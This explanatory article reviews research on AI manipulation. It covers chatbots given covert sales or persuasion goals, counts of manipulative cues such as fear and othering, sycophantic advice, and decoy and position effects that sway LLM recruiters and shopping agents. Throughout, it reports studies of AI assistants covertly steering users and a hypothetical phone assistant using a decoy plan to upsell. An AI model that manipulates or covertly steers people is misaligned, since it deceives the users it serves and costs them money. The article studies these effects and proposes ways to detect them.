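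People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the finance experiments, 52% of those who read cards put some of a real bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% after the two kinds of chat. In the policy experiments, 12% of card readers gave up part of their bonus for a cause, compared with 15% after either kind of chat, but this difference could be due to chance. The health chats had no clear effect on spending.

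Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States.

Many participants seem not to have noticed that the chatbot was taking sides. When it had only a covert goal, people in the policy experiments rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, and people in the finance experiments rated it 3.8 for putting their best decision first. Even the version instructed to manipulate people averaged 3.5 for balance in the policy experiments. The phone company's customer might well trust her assistant in the same way.

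### What changed people's minds

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative cues in the policy chats: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, "othering and maligning" (setting a group apart and blaming or disparaging it), casting doubt on people's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

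The first model used cues more than three times as often but changed only slightly more minds, so the cues can't account for most of the persuasion. People who chatted with a model that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt its position, while othering and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more persuasion. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. If the model appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, fear would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

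The percentages are approximate because another language model did the counting. It was right on about 95% of clear examples that experts had labelled, but agreed with human readers on only 57% of a deliberately hard set. If it made similar mistakes in both kinds of chat, though, those mistakes would not explain the large gap between 30.3% and 8.8%.

If the cues didn't persuade people, facts and arguments probably did. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and others, which found that an AI system's persuasiveness depended more on how much factual material it offered than on personalisation or model size. Persuading people with facts can be fair, but this model was promoting one side, so it may have selected facts that helped that side. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this cherry-picking, which none of the eight cues covers.

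### How to measure a list

The cues cover part of what the treasurer does. Writing that "library extremists" want Sunday opening is close to othering. A straw man or a slippery slope can work as an appeal to fear, which Akbulut and colleagues define as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. But none of the cues records which options a reply contains.

The experiments also gave people only two options. For participants in Britain and the United States, the steady fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. If the model had mentioned a third fund that could gain or lose 60%, the risky fund would have looked moderate, and the reply would have counted as free of manipulation.

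Akbulut and colleagues left this technique out partly because they distinguish manipulation from nudging, which they describe as changing how a choice is arranged. El-Sayed and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later study, had argued that some such changes are manipulative.

Researchers could measure this tactic by giving an AI assistant a catalogue of ten phone plans and asking it to show a customer three. One version of the assistant would have no sales goal, a second would have a covert goal of selling the $35 plan, and a third would covertly try to sell the $20 plan. If the $60 plan appeared in 20% of the lists made without a goal and 70% of those meant to sell the $35 plan, the assistant would be choosing options for how they make the others look. The researchers could then show the lists to people and see which plans they bought.

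The version without a goal is needed for comparison because even a helpful assistant will sometimes list an expensive plan. Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison in conversations with simulated people. The judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help someone decide, 22.3% when it had a covert goal, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate.

El-Sayed and colleagues suggest training software to flag manipulative replies. This could work well for threats or false promises, which are visible in the text. It would work less well for the $60 plan, because an honest assistant might have sent the same reply. Detecting the tactic requires comparing many replies, which usually only the company that runs the assistant has.

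### Advice that moves people towards the middle

An assistant can also be biased towards whatever its user already thinks. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many worry that it drives people to extremes. If so, ordinary AI advice would push people the opposite way from extremeness aversion.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Each person faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with an ordinary assistant for up to four minutes, for others with a version instructed to boost their confidence in their leaning, and for the rest they had no chat.

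The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. But the chat brought the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without the chat, those choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chat to push people further apart. That effect came close to statistical significance in only one of the 30 tasks, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. This task is the most like shopping, but one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

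The more sycophantic version did not significantly change the gap compared with no chat. It raised considerations supporting people's existing views 77% of the time, so they heard fewer reasons to change their minds. Sycophancy seems to push people's views apart, but in the ordinary assistant something else outweighed this effect.

The most likely explanation is that the assistant gave people useful information. About 38% of the points the ordinary assistant raised went against the person's leaning, and people may not have thought of those points themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

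Whether moving someone towards a middle option is manipulation depends on what moved her. A person who planned to put all her savings into shares may choose to invest only half after an assistant points out that she needs the money next year, which is relevant to her decision. But a customer who takes a $35 data plan because a $60 one has appeared hasn't learned anything about how much data she uses.

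Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between two groups and kept the options the same, so their experiment also didn't test whether people prefer a middle option.

Their result is reassuring about assistants with no stake in the outcome. It is less informative about the phone company's assistant, which would favour the $35 plan whatever the customer was leaning towards. If the assistant moved both groups towards that plan by the same amount, the gap between them wouldn't change, so this method wouldn't detect the influence. Akbulut and colleagues avoided the problem by checking whether people moved towards the model's own goal.

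### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 prohibits the techniques it covers only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote set other conditions for the ban. The system had to use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision and caused a decision the person would not otherwise have made.

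The phone company's assistant would probably pass a test like that, because a customer who takes the $35 plan when she needed the $20 one loses $180 a year, which is annoying but hardly significant harm. The case for significant harm would be stronger if the assistant had made a sensible medical treatment look extreme.

Small losses can add up, however. If a million customers each lost $180, the total would be $180 million, and the draft did mention harm to a group of people. Akbulut and colleagues similarly say that minor harm to individuals can become large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they measured effects below the legal threshold. They also count using manipulative techniques as a harm in itself, even when nobody gives in.

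It would also be hard to show that the list caused the decision. A regulator would need to know what customers choose when the $60 plan isn't listed. The company could find out in an afternoon by showing different customers different lists, but a customer couldn't tell from the record of her own chat.

### When an AI system chooses

A customer who distrusts the phone company's assistant might have her own AI assistant choose from the list of three plans. It is debatable whether anyone can manipulate a program in the philosophical sense, but if the list sways the program, the customer is harmed.

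Early evidence suggested that lists of options could sway AI systems. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care, and another had six years of clinical decisions and three of patient care. The instructions said that the two qualifications were equally important.

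The researchers then added a decoy with two years and five years, who was worse than the first candidate on both counts. Across six occupations, such a decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. A warning about decoys in the instructions didn't remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by sending a second, worse CV under another name.

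They also found strong indications of a compromise effect in GPT-4, and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. For example, one added candidate had one year of the first kind of experience and eight of the second. This put the candidate with three and six years between the new candidate and the one with six and three, and GPT-4 became more likely to choose the middle candidate. All three had nine years in total. The instructions also asked for extensive expertise in both areas, which is a reason to reject someone with only one year in one of them, but not to prefer the candidate with three and six years to the one with six and three.

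### Shopping agents

Newer studies have tested shopping agents, AI systems that browse and buy for a user. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main tests, an agent looked at two similar products in an online shop and put one in the basket. The researchers sometimes added a line to one of the product pages, saying, for example, that the product was a best seller or that a newer version was available.

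Thirty people made the same kinds of choice for comparison. An added line changed their chance of picking a product by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the viewing order by 4. The agents' responses were often three to ten times as large as people's, and the largest exceeded 90 points. Thirty people is a small comparison group, but a difference of that size is unlikely to disappear in a larger one.

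A big response isn't always bad, because some of the pairs had the same rating and price, and an agent choosing between two nearly identical kettles may as well take the best seller. The customer's concern is how much more the agent would pay for the best seller.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time, to measure the sentence's effect. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

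In six of their tests, the added sentence won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, so all six looked about equally powerful. But the extra price that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest sentence was worth $1.60 and the strongest $21.40. (Each test used only six pairs of products, so the exact figures are less certain than the number of trials suggests.)

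One of the strongest effects came from wording that added no information. A product described on its page as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers could cost considerably more than one described as returned by 1 in 10. The treasurer might similarly describe the same library budget in two ways.

The models also tended to choose whichever product came first. If researchers keep swapping the two products, a model that always picks the first will choose each one half the time, so it will look unbiased. Position matters in longer lists too. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

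Affonso simulated a market in which an online platform ranks products, six sellers describe them and an AI agent buys. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error which strategies made money. When both learned, customers ended up 37% worse off than in a fair market, although nobody in the simulation had planned to exploit the agent or knew how it worked. A phone company could arrive at the three-plan list the same way, by keeping whichever replies sold the most.

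In Affonso's simulation, decoys alone did almost no harm, while the agent's preference for products near the top of the list did a great deal of harm. This is weak evidence about real agents, because Affonso supplied the biases himself and represented a decoy as a fixed bonus for the product it was meant to help, so the agent never judged a product extreme by comparing it with two others.

The main tests by Cherep and colleagues and by Buecheler and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they offered only two options at a time. The evidence for a compromise effect in AI choosers therefore comes mainly from GPT-4's hiring decisions. Buecheler and colleagues' method could provide better evidence. Researchers could offer an agent headphones at $100 and $150, find the price at which it is equally likely to choose either, then add a $300 pair. If the agent would now pay $20 more for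 the middle pair, the extra option is worth $20 to the seller.

The resident who covered the $1.6 million budget couldn't forget it, but someone using an AI to choose a plan can open a new conversation and list only the $20 and $35 plans. The $60 unlimited plan then can't influence the answer, unless the assistant keeps memories from earlier chats. The user can tell it that she uses 8 gigabytes a month and ask twice, with the plans in a different order each time. If it recommends the $20 plan from the list of two and the $35 plan from the list of three, the unlimited plan made the difference.
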